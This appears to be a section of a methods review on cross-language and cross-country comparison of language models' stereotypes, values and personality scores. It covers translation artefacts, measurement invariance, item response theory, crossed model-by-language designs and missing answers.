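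Locally written items can cover subjects that nobody writing in English would think of. They suit local users best, but He and van de Vijver warn that scores on them can't be compared numerically with scores from another country's test. The mixed approach is a sensible compromise. Every model answers a common set of carefully translated questions, so that results can be compared across languages, and a local set in each language, to show what the common set leaves out.

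Researchers can still compare an American and a Chinese model if both answer the adapted question about the uncle, just as they can compare two models scored under one country's rules in the child-safety test.

### Why a fluent machine translation can shift a score

Researchers often machine-translate an English test and compare a model's scores in the two languages. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) examined this practice for tests of social stereotypes. Kumar used Google Translate to translate 362 English items, including 200 from the StereoSet benchmark and 125 from the BBQ benchmark, into seven languages, then ran every version through ten open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

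Each item has a short context and two continuations. In one item, an elderly woman tries to set up a new smartphone, and she either needs constant help or manages alone. The test measures which continuation the model assigns a higher probability, so small differences between the two matter a lot. In Korean, the translator often gave one continuation a polite verb ending and the other a plain one. Each sentence could be fluent on its own, but the mismatch could make one more probable for a reason unrelated to age.

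Other translations changed or removed the contrast the item was testing. The name "Ebony" became a kind of wood, and "dumb" became "mute" in Hindi. Kumar had to drop 37 translated items because their two continuations had become identical, often because "he" and "she" had the same translation.

Tokenization creates a further problem, because models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens in different languages. Kumar's stereotype score is

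$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)} + e^{\ell(s^-)}}$$

where $\ell(s^+)$ and $\ell(s^-)$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped continuation. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Suppose the continuations differ in one word, and the stereotyped word has a log-probability 2 higher. If each continuation has 10 tokens, the averages differ by 0.2 and the score is 0.55. If another language needs 20 tokens, the averages differ by 0.1 and the score falls to about 0.525, although the preference for that word is the same.

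This happened in Hindi, where scores were on average only 0.08 from neutral, against 0.12 in English. When Kumar summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the Hindi scores were slightly further from neutral than the English ones (0.39 against 0.35). However, summing favours whichever continuation is shorter.

### How large a gap appears with no change of language?

Kumar measured a "noise floor", the gap that the same procedure produces when the language doesn't change. Kumar machine-translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, then had the models score the resulting English. The typical gap from the original was 0.008.

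Most of that floor comes from having a limited number of items. Rewording moved single items up or down with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Even if those movements were pure chance, the average over $n$ items would typically end up this far from zero:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} = 0.20\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 360}} \approx 0.008$$

The table shows Kumar's results as averages over the ten models, except in the last row, which gives medians. "Carry-over" is how much of an item's English score remains after the change. At 1 the preference is fully preserved, and at 0 the English score does not help predict the new one.

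| Version | Average score | Gap from English | Models with a statistically reliable drop | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .536 | – | – | – |
| Spanish | .528 | .007 | 0 of 10 | .37 |
| French | .519 | .017 | 1 of 10 | .38 |
| Chinese | .517 | .019 | 3 of 10 | .36 |
| Arabic | .516 | .020 | 5 of 10 | .18 |
| Korean | .510 | .026 | 5 of 10 | .14 |
| Swahili | .505 | .029 | 6 of 10 | .26 |
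| Hindi | .506 | .030 | 8 of 10 | .15 |
| English, reworded | – | .008 | 0 of 10 | .66 |

The ten models all read the same translations, so their results are not independent. Kumar therefore averaged the models' changes on each item and compared the result with the effect of rewording the English. The drop was clearly larger in Hindi, Swahili and Korean than in reworded English, borderline in Arabic, Chinese and French, and not detectably larger in Spanish. Most of the drop came from the StereoSet items. For a single model, the test would detect a true shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time, and Kumar estimates that detecting such shifts reliably would take about 850 items per language.

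### Does a lower score mean less bias?

The carry-over figures suggest that models aren't fairer in Hindi than in English, although the table could be read that way. An item's English score correlated at .48 with its score after rewording, but at only .23 with its score after translation. The models hadn't become indifferent, because in the other translations their scores were about as far from neutral as in English, or further. They had strong preferences on different items, and these partly cancelled in the average.

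For example, when the smartphone item was in English, Qwen, Mistral and Aya-23 all strongly preferred the continuation in which the woman needs help, with scores from 0.83 to 0.93. Aya-23's preference held in Chinese (0.88) but reversed in Spanish (0.32). Qwen's preference held in Spanish (0.72) but reversed slightly in Swahili (0.41).

Bad translation explains only part of this. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each translation kept the original contrast, and 69% did so fully. The imperfect translations fell further below English than the faithful ones (0.033 against 0.018). But when Kumar kept only the faithful translations, the drop beyond the effect of rewording barely changed, from 0.020 to 0.018, and the correlation with English rose only to .27. With fewer items left, only Hindi still showed a clear drop on its own. No native speaker checked Claude's judgments, so some subtle errors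 probably remain in the translations it rated faithful.

The noise floor may also be too low for judging translations. When text is translated into German and back, the second step can restore the original English words even if the German was slightly off, the weakness Brislin saw in back-translation. Round trips through German returned 28% of the text unchanged. A one-way translation into Korean has no second step that could hide its errors.

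To test whether scores in other languages are simply less reliable, Kumar also had another model reword Hindi and Spanish items within the same language. Scores before and after rewording correlated at .84 in Hindi and .82 in Spanish, so they are fairly stable. However, the rewordings kept the crucial words and left 41% of the text fields unchanged, so .84 isn't directly comparable with .23. Kumar acknowledges that we can't tell from the data whether the models have different associations in Hindi or whether translation changed what the items express.

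The prompt language can also change which model appears more stereotyped. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than Meta's Llama in English (.552 to .534) but lower in Swahili (.493 to .509). Both gaps are small, and Kumar warns against using the scores to choose between models.

Ordinary coding mistakes can distort results even more. In one release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the *anti*-stereotype, so researchers can easily read the labels backwards. They can also easily make the mistake of assuming that BBQ lists its answers in a fixed order. When Kumar deliberately made both mistakes, the average English score fell to 0.49 and none of the drops was reliable, so the study would have reported that language makes no difference. Reading a few items next to their labels would reveal the first mistake.

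### Benchmarks rebuilt for one culture

Even a perfect translation of BBQ would mostly test stereotypes familiar to Americans. Other researchers have rebuilt the benchmark for individual cultures, in versions such as KoBBQ for Korea and CBBQ for China. Kumar notes that, according to KoBBQ, many BBQ items don't transfer to Korean as written. Anyone rebuilding a test can keep the items that transfer, change the group named in others, drop those that make no sense locally and add new ones.

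Kumar wrote 21 items directly in the seven other languages to show what translation leaves out. These items cover subjects such as caste in Hindi, university prestige in Korean and tribal affiliation in Swahili. A model could ignore every American stereotype in the translated test and still assume that a graduate of a lesser-known Korean university is stupid.

A translated benchmark can therefore test whether a stereotype known in English also appears when someone uses the model in Korean. A rebuilt benchmark is better for testing whether the model repeats stereotypes that would harm people in Korea. Running Kumar's ten models on KoBBQ and CBBQ would show whether the models that scored low on the translated items also avoid local stereotypes.

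### Steps that need people

Survey researchers also test translations through cognitive interviews, which the Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines* describe as a way to learn how respondents understand a question and arrive at an answer. In an older version, which Brislin recommended, interviewers pick some respondents at random and ask "What do you mean?" after certain answers. A bizarre explanation suggests that the question didn't convey its intended meaning.

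There is no clear equivalent for a language model. A researcher can ask it why it told Joy to go to the police, but its explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour barely matched what people saw in their replies. A safer substitute is to ask factual questions, such as whether the brother is older or younger and what he did. Wrong answers would show that the model misread the item, although right answers wouldn't prove that it understood "should" as a moral question.

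Comparing a test with its translation is easier with models than with people. Brislin divided the 80 students into groups because people who have just answered a questionnaire in English may remember their answers when they see it in Chamorro. A model can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so researchers can compare its answers item by item.

It is still worth interviewing people who speak the language before giving the test to any model. If Chinese readers think the burglary question is about what the law requires, the translation needs fixing, regardless of how the models answer.

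## What must hold before two groups' scores can be compared?

Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Two groups can understand a question the same way but use the answer scale differently, or the question can measure a value well in one group and poorly in the other. Psychologists look for these problems by testing for measurement invariance, which means examining a large set of answers for statistical signs that the relationship between the answers and the value being measured differs between the groups.

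### From a trait to an answer

Most of these tests start from an equation called the factor model. For a respondent's answer $x$ to one item,

$$x = \tau + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the construct, which nobody can observe directly. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when $\xi$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer, including chance. Every item has its own loading and intercept.

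Suppose the statement "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8. People whose respect for authority is at level 2 will answer 2.6 on average, and people at level 3 will answer 3.4.

Sühr and colleagues use a strict definition of invariance that Meredith proposed in 1993. If $F$ is the distribution of answers and $g$ is the respondent's group, then

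$$F(x \mid \xi, g) = F(x \mid \xi)$$

Ideally, once we know someone's level of the construct, knowing their group wouldn't help us predict their answers. Few questionnaires meet this condition, so researchers usually test three weaker conditions, each adding a requirement to the one before.

### What each level permits

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
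|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the construct | The structure of the construct |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things, such as age or income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes a scale that fails at the first level. The World Values Survey asked people in 60 countries which features are essential to democracy. One scale combines answers that treat military rule or rule by religious authorities as essential. In some countries, people who give one of these answers don't tend to give the other, because someone can consider military rule essential to democracy but not religious rule. Two countries could therefore have the same average for different reasons.

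Metric invariance requires each item's loading to be the same in both groups. Suppose that respect for authority rises by one unit with every twenty years of age in both groups, but the item's loading is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Over twenty years, answers rise by 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that age matters twice as much in A. Chen (2008) studied how unequal loadings distort such comparisons.

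For a comparison of averages, the intercepts must match too. Suppose that both groups have an average level of 2 and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 1.0 in group A and 1.4 in group B:

$$\bar{x}_A = 1.0 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6, \qquad \bar{x}_B = 1.4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.0$$

The whole gap of 0.4 comes from the test. The test could also hide a real difference. If group A's level were 2.5, both groups would average 3.0. The loadings are equal in this example, so a researcher could still fairly compare how respect for authority changes with age in the two groups.

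The European Values Study asks people how concerned they are about the living conditions of various groups, including Europeans and immigrants. In an earlier analysis, Lomazzi found metric but not scalar invariance for these questions. In *Context Matters*, Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026) looked for the reason in answers from more than 36,000 people in EU countries. They suggest that "immigrants" may bring to mind asylum seekers in one country and foreign workers in another, and that "Europeans" is just as vague. The items' intercepts varied with how close people feel to Europe, how many immigrants arrive and which cultural values prevail. A country's higher average may therefore partly reflect which people its respondents had in mind.

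### How the test works, and a bias it misses

To test the three levels, researchers fit the factor model to all the groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally force the intercepts to be equal too. If a restriction makes the model fit the answers noticeably worse, that level fails. Under one popular rule, a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (which normally runs from 0 to 1) is a warning if other measures of fit also worsen. Some researchers suggest allowing a drop of 0.02 when there are more than ten groups. These cutoffs are conventions, so the same questionnaire can pass under one and fail under another.

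Passing doesn't prove that a questionnaire is unbiased. Suppose it has ten items like the one above, and all ten have an intercept of 1.4 in group B instead of 1.0. Group B then averages 3.0 on every item. But intercepts of 1.0 and a level of 2.5 would give the same averages, since $1.0 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 3.0$. The software can't distinguish the two explanations, so the questionnaire would pass and group B would appear to respect authority more. If only one item had the higher intercept, it would stand out against the other nine.

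This matters a lot for language models, because many of them tend to give high or low numbers on every item. Reverse-keyed items make this tendency detectable. Without them, a questionnaire could easily pass an invariance test even if the difference between the groups' scores is mostly response bias.

### Finding the biased item

Item bias, also called differential item functioning, concerns one question at a time. The simplest way to find it is to match respondents on their total score. Suppose we take everyone in Poland and Australia who got 30 of the 40 questions right on a geography test. If 90% of these Poles and 60% of these Australians know the capital of Poland, and similar gaps appear at other totals, the question favours Poles. Without matching, the gap might only mean that the Poles knew more geography. The total includes the suspect question, so researchers often remove flagged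 questions from the total and match again.

Item response theory replaces the total with an estimate of each respondent's ability. In its simplest form, the probability that respondent $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability and $b_j$ the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. Researchers estimate the difficulties separately in each group, put them on a common scale and look for questions whose difficulty has changed. Fuller versions add a discrimination parameter, for how sharply a question separates strong respondents from weak ones, and a guessing parameter, for how often a very weak respondent would get it right. On a values questionnaire, $\theta$ becomes the level of the value and $b$ the level at which someone becomes as likely to agree as to disagree.

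Both methods compare one question with the rest of the test. If every question favours Poles equally, neither will flag any of them.

### What happened to translated maths questions

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this theory to two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 language models 250 maths problems in eleven languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions, in seven languages, from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from business to medicine. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

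The questions' order of difficulty was moderately consistent across languages, with an average correlation of about .50 for maths and .52 for MMLU. Discrimination hardly carried over (about .10). Noise can't explain the low correlation, because when the researchers split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination in the same language from each half, the estimates correlated at .61.

Dhar and colleagues then looked for item bias relative to English. Matching models on ability doesn't work well for this, because the language changes how well a model performs. A model that gets 60% right in Swahili may be much stronger than one that gets 60% right in English. So they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking had changed least across languages. If the anchors are one unit harder in Swahili than in English and another question is 2.5 units harder, they attribute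 one unit to the language and the remaining 1.5 to a shift in that question.

By this method, an average of 48.3% of the tested maths problems had shifted significantly, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. For MMLU the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The flagged items had shifted by about 38 percentage points on average, so suitable models that get a question right half the time in English might get it right 12% or 88% of the time in translation.

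The percentages are probably somewhat too high. The significance tests treat the models as independent, although many open-weight models are variants of the same few originals. The researchers also chose the anchors for their stability in the same data they used to test the other items. They had no baseline for rewording within English, like the one in Kumar's study of stereotypes, to show how many items shift without a change of language.

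High overall agreement between languages can also hide many shifted items. Questions in science and medicine kept their order of difficulty better than questions in other subjects, but science and engineering had the highest share of flagged items (45%) and the humanities the lowest (24%). This could happen if science questions vary more in difficulty, because it would then take larger shifts to change their order.

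The shifts had a limited effect on how the models ranked. Dhar and colleagues used item difficulties in one language to pick the more informative half of the items, then used that half to rank other models in another language. This ranking correlated with the ranking from all the items at .95 for maths and .88 for MMLU. Models of very different ability will usually stay in order even if the difficulty of many items shifts.

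Expecting the same for values would be risky. A maths problem has a correct answer, and stronger models solve more of nearly every kind of problem, so there is something like a common ability to measure. A values questionnaire may not measure any common trait in language models, because their answers to items on the same value are often inconsistent once forward- and reverse-keyed items are balanced. Two flagship assistants may also differ much less in values than a hundred assorted models differ in ability, in which case a few shifted items could change their order.

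Anchors are also harder to justify in a values test than in a maths test. We have good reason to think that 17 × 6 is the same problem in Telugu, but it is much less obvious which moral questions stay the same across languages. If a model condemns disobedience more strongly in Hindi, the translation may have made the act sound worse, or the model may really judge it more harshly in that language. A shift that would be a flaw in a maths question could therefore be the very difference a values test is meant to measure.

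The study shows how often a translated question works differently from the original, even in a subject that should be fairly easy to translate. I expect the wording of moral questions to cause at least as much trouble, although nobody has tested that with a hundred models.

### Does failing the test matter?

Survey researchers fail to find scalar invariance so often, especially when they compare many countries, that some of them blame the tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that a main cause of failure is that answers can vary less when a country's average is near either end of the scale. If nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, there is little variation for other answers to correlate with. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group with an average of $m$ can have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 but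 less than 0.05 when the average is 0.05. The item's loading may then be low in a country even though people there understand the question well.

Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test doesn't show that people understood the items differently, and that failure doesn't affect how a construct relates to other variables. They would rather judge a scale by those relationships. In an earlier exchange, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objected that scholars reject scales for lacking "internal coherence" even when the scales are strongly linked to what they should predict.

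This position partly depends on a different idea of what a scale is. The factor model assumes that a trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. But researchers can define an index by its parts. A cost-of-living index is useful even if the prices of bread and rent move independently. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* defends its authoritarian scale this way after the scale fails the configural test.

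Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that Welzel and colleagues had given too little reason to treat values as an index of this kind and had not discussed how hard such an index is to validate. They also objected that anyone who correlates countries' averages with something else has already assumed the averages are comparable.

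*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, a commentary by Fischer and colleagues, accepts that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but warns that bias can produce the correlations a researcher expects. Suppose that people in poorer countries tend to agree with any statement. A religiosity scale on which agreement always counts as more religious would then correlate with poverty, as most theories predict, even if it measured only the tendency to agree. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered both sets of critics with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales create non-invariance. The proof supports their point about arithmetic, but it can't rule out other causes in a particular survey, such as the vagueness of the word "immigrants".

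The dispute has centred on Welzel's own index of emancipative values, which combines support for personal autonomy, equality, having a say in public life, and free choice over matters such as abortion and divorce. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) found that the index was not invariant across countries or cultural zones in the World Values Survey and that it mixed several different values. The part about free choice was comparable under a more lenient test, so parts of an index may be comparable even when the whole is not. This matters for language models because *GYROval* scores them on emancipative values.

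More recently, some psychologists have argued that invariance testing is rarely appropriate for comparing societies. Psychometricians developed it largely to make tests fair when schools and employers select individuals, where group differences unrelated to ability are a nuisance. But researchers who compare societies often want to find the influence of laws, religion and institutions, and a strict invariance test may lead them to discard the items that show this influence best. In Libya, for example, same-sex relationships are illegal, and an overwhelming majority of respondents reject homosexuality. One researcher might call a survey item about homosexuality biased because people may fear answering otherwise, while another might say the law is part of the culture the survey is meant to describe.

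Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed invariance test is a reason to investigate and doesn't by itself prove that respondents misunderstood the questions. But their critics have the stronger case about claims that one group holds a value more strongly than another, because finding an expected correlation doesn't show how much of the gap in scores comes from the way the value was measured.

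Comparing AI models is often more like selecting individuals than studying societies. A ministry choosing between a Chinese and an American assistant, for example, needs to know that the test treats both fairly. The alternative Welzel and colleagues prefer is also hard to use here, because questionnaires have mostly failed to predict what models do. Their warning about the ends of scales still applies, for instance to a model that always gives the maximum answer.

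### When only some items match

Researchers who can't establish full invariance have several fallbacks. The oldest is partial invariance, which requires at least half of a construct's items to have equal loadings, intercepts or both. Suppose four items each have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1.0 in both groups, except that one item's intercept is 1.4 in group B. If both groups average 2 on the construct, group A's raw average score is 2.6 and group B's is 2.7. A researcher who lets that item's intercept differ between the groups will correctly find no difference in the construct.

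This works because the other three items are sound. If three items had the higher intercept and only one were sound, the same procedure would probably treat the sound item as the exception and show a difference that doesn't exist. The data can show that items are inconsistent, but researchers need other evidence, such as a translator's judgement, to decide which are wrong.

Approximate invariance allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, researchers specify in advance how much variation they expect. Early work allowed a variance of 0.05, but later simulations suggest that ranking groups accurately may require a variance of 0.005 to 0.01. A variance of 0.01 means a typical difference of about 0.1 from the average, so the intercept gap of 0.4 in the worked example would be much too large. The method works best when the differences are small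 and cancel out, and it can mislead when a few groups are very unusual.

A third method, alignment, estimates group averages that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across groups, with the remaining differences concentrated in a few items. It gave usable country averages for the liberal scale in the democracy study, where the Bayesian method did not. It could not do the same for the questions about Europeans and immigrants, because too many of their parameters differed. Critics worry that alignment can shrink true differences between groups to make the items agree.

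### Language models as respondents

All these methods were designed for surveys with hundreds or thousands of people in each group. To use them on language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as a respondent and a group.

| Groups | Respondents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of origin | The models made in each country | Too few independent models |
| Prompt languages | The same models in each language | A model's values may truly differ by language |
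| Single models, or model-language pairs | Repeated runs or assigned characters | The answers vary by chance or through role-play |

The first design fits the question of how Chinese and American models differ, but it has the worst shortage of respondents. A factor model with ten items has about thirty loadings, intercepts and error variances to estimate in each group. Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese and ten American models, a large sample for this field, but ten models per group are too few to estimate thirty parameters reliably.

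Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Sühr and colleagues note that a popular leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few originals. *GYROval* warns that with only 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8–12% of the time. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. It could include every released model or only those with many users, and the two could give quite different results.

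The third design can produce as many answers as a researcher can pay for. However, even if a questionnaire is invariant between the characters that Qwen plays and those that GPT plays, it may not fairly compare Qwen and GPT as their developers ship them. Sühr and colleagues say that researchers should justify whether they treat a model as an individual or a population, and shouldn't decide case by case for convenience.

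They also doubt that a test stays invariant between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer who trains a model on law can raise its average score without making it more generally intelligent. Values tests have the same weakness. If a company trains its model to give cautious answers about abortion, the intercept of an item on abortion changes, even though the model's general views on personal freedom may stay the same.

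Because of these problems, some researchers use simpler checks and say so. Shao and colleagues subtracted each model's English answer from its Chinese answer to the same item and looked for items with consistent gaps. They decline to call this differential item functioning because they did not adjust for any underlying trait, which would have been very difficult with only nine models.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested whether a comparison of models gives the same result in another language. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They acknowledge that this is not a full test of measurement invariance. Five models make ten pairs, and four or five of those pairs changed order between English and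 each of the other languages, depending on the language and axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others.

This is less serious than it sounds, because some of the models were nearly tied. On the economic axis in English, the three GPT models were within 0.07 points of each other. All four reversals between English and Spanish on that axis involve Mistral Large, which moved from the rightmost position to the leftmost. *GYROval* compared eleven models and found that their English and Russian rankings agreed closely. A ranking is more likely to stay the same across languages when the models are far apart, so a study should report the gaps between models as well as their order.

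Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether faulty translation explained the shifts. They retranslated the questionnaire with DeepL, which changed 55 of the 62 Spanish items. Of the thirteen shifts that had been robust to the choice of items, twelve stayed robust and kept their direction. The exception was Mistral Large's shift on the economic axis in Spanish, which had accounted for all four reversals.

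Before looking at any answers, the researchers also checked all 62 items for changes of meaning in the official Spanish version and flagged ten. Leaving those ten out did not change the direction of any robust shift between Spanish and English. This check is a rough counterpart to partial invariance that works even with five models. It also avoids the main weakness of the statistical version, because the researchers chose the suspect items by reading them rather than by seeing which ones disagreed with the majority.

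## Which matters more, where a model was made or the language it is asked in?

Some researchers compare Chinese models questioned in Chinese with American models questioned in English, as in the study of debate statements. If the answers differ, researchers can't tell whether the models or the languages caused the difference, no matter how many more questions they ask this way.

A crossed design avoids the problem by asking every model in every language. *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, which appeared in the journal *Royal Society Open Science* in September 2026, used one. As the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reports in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers at a Chinese university gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral. Each model completed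 it 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat did so in French as well. Two of the models had these average scores for openness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | English | Chinese | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | 4.385 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | 4.595 |
| GPT-4o minus DeepSeek-V3 | +0.36 | −0.78 | −0.21 |

Someone who tested only in English would report that the American model is more open, while someone who tested only in Chinese would report that the Chinese model is, by twice the margin. Testing each model in its home language would show almost no difference (4.74 versus 4.81).

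### What home-language testing leaves out

We can split the score of model $m$ in language $l$ into four parts:

$$y_{ml} = \mu + a_m + b_l + c_{ml}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all four scores, $a_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $b_l$ is the language's average minus $\mu$. The last term, the interaction, is what the specific pairing of model and language adds. DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.21 higher than GPT-4o on average, and Chinese scores are 0.14 lower than English ones on average. The interaction is larger than either of these differences. Each model scores 0.285 higher in its developer's language than the averages predict, and 0.285 lower in the other.

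Subtracting one home-language score from the other gives

$$y_{\text{DS,zh}} - y_{\text{GPT,en}} = (a_{\text{DS}} - a_{\text{GPT}}) + (b_{\text{zh}} - b_{\text{en}}) = 0.21 - 0.14 = 0.07$$

Home-language testing measures the sum of the model difference and the language difference, and cannot separate them. It also misses the interaction between model and language. With two models and two languages, the interaction is the same for both home pairings, so it cancels out when their scores are compared. In this table, the interaction accounts for 84% of the variation between the four scores, the models for 11% and the languages for 5%. For these two models, most of the variation therefore comes from how model and language combine, rather than from either alone.

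GPT-4o's drop of 0.71 is equivalent to eight or nine of the twelve openness items each falling by one step. The crossed design helps rule out the possibility that the Chinese translation simply made the items harder to agree with. That should have lowered DeepSeek-V3's score too, but that score rose by 0.43. A general habit of agreeing is also an unlikely cause, because half of the items are reverse-keyed. The two models may still have read a few of the Chinese items differently, which thirty repetitions of the same twelve items can't rule out.

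These four scores are probably not typical, because five models, five traits and two languages make 50 averages, and a news report tends to pick striking ones. PCWPlus reports that other traits also varied with language, but that each model answered fairly consistently. None of the models closely matched people in its developer's country, so the higher openness in the home language doesn't show that a model has absorbed its home culture. Both models are also old now.

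### Separating the language from the person asking

The language of a prompt combines several influences. Switching from English to Chinese changes the wording, the part of the training text that the prompt most resembles, and the clues the model has about the user. A model asked a question in Chinese may respond as if the user lives in China, even if the user is a student in Vancouver.

Researchers can test whether a model treats language as a clue about the user by stating a country in the prompt and varying it independently of the language. For example, they can ask a question in English or Chinese and, in either language, request an answer from an American or a Chinese perspective. If the answers change with the stated country but not with the language, the model was probably using language mainly as a clue about the user.

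*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) did this on a large scale. It gave ten models 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in eleven languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. Each item came in four prompt variants, some of which asked the model to answer from a particular culture's perspective. The study collected 332,640 responses, or twelve for each combination of model, item, language and variant.

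Changing the prompt's language and naming a cultural perspective both affected the answers. Naming a perspective brought them closer to the survey answers of people in that country than using the country's language did. Doing both was no better than naming the perspective in an English prompt. One possible explanation is that language is partly a weak clue about who is asking, which adds nothing once the prompt gives that information directly. There may also be a limit to how much any prompt can change these models' answers.

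The models' origin made little difference. All ten gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive answers on some, such as social tolerance. Regardless of the prompt, their answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Neutral answers may partly explain this, since answering near the midpoint also raised alignment in Wightman and colleagues' study.

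A language can also change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a study by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein that tested three older models in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but not in the way people's survey answers do. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice in 35 languages, and all five favoured long-term orientation, which surveys associate most with East Asia. Americans score much lower, so the models don't resemble them on this dimension.

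*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that language had a more consistent effect. When GPT was given a large set of measures from cultural psychology in English and Chinese, its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, treating people as parts of their relationships and groups, and more holistic, explaining events more by their context. *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the study also covered Ernie, and that the tendencies changed with the language of the prompt. So an American and a Chinese model shifted the same way, unlike GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on openness. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties and different Chinese models.

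*The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) objects that these measures were made for people, and that a model can produce collectivist text without having a social orientation. It also argues that the effect might come from unbalanced training data, the structure of the languages or the way models split text into tokens. The crossed design can show that the language made a difference, but explaining why takes further experiments, such as rewording the questions within Chinese. The third objection is that Lu and colleagues withheld their test items and prompt templates. This is the most serious objection for anyone using the result, because outsiders can't check whether the Chinese and English versions mean the same thing.

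All of these studies except Kharchenko's rely on questionnaires or similar measures. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the audit that includes the eldest child with a career offer abroad, also varies language and stated country separately, but with requests for advice. This is much closer to how people use the models. The audit has only ten such requests, however, which limits what it can say about advice in general. Suppose that changing the language moves the advice by different amounts on different requests, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. The average over ten requests then has a standard error of

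$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.16$$

so an average shift of less than about a third of a point could easily be an accident of which ten requests the researchers wrote.

It is also unclear whether a model should answer the same way in every language. *AIPsychoBench* compares models' psychological test scores across eight languages. Many bilingual people say their own personality changes somewhat when they switch languages, although researchers in this area sometimes assume that a bilingual person would get the same result in either one. A shift in a model's score is therefore not automatically an error or a peculiarity of machines. How much shift is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A company that promises the same medical advice to all its customers should worry about any shift, while a writing assistant may need to be more formal in Korean than in English.

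### When a model won't answer

The nine-model study by Shao and colleagues is the most useful comparison that varies both origin and language, partly because it records missing answers as results. They gave each model 157 questionnaire items in both languages. If a model refused, said that an item did not apply to an AI or gave an unusable reply, they asked again, up to five attempts in total. They counted an item as unanswered only if every attempt failed.

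The three Chinese models left 26.4% of items unanswered, and the six American ones left 6.8%. The gap between languages was smaller, with 17.2% unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. On this measure, origin seems to matter more than language. But the models within each group also vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash left 16.8% unanswered and the cheaper Flash-Lite left 1.9%, so two American models from the same company differ by almost as much as the two countries' averages.

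Every model skipped more items in English than in Chinese, but the size of this gap also varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 44.9% of items unanswered in English and 30.7% in Chinese. Kimi K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English but only 6.5% in Chinese, which is about the average for American models across both languages. A study that tested Kimi only in English would therefore greatly overstate how often it skips items in general.

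These gaps also affect the scores, because Shao and colleagues calculated each trait score from whichever items a model had answered. DeepSeek's English scores rest on only about 55% of the items, and its Chinese scores on about 69%, so part of any difference between them may come from averaging different questions. Models most often skipped questions about extraversion, emotional stability and loyalty, and nearly always answered questions about dominance or cruelty, so the missing items were not a random sample. Missing answers can also unbalance a questionnaire that started with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

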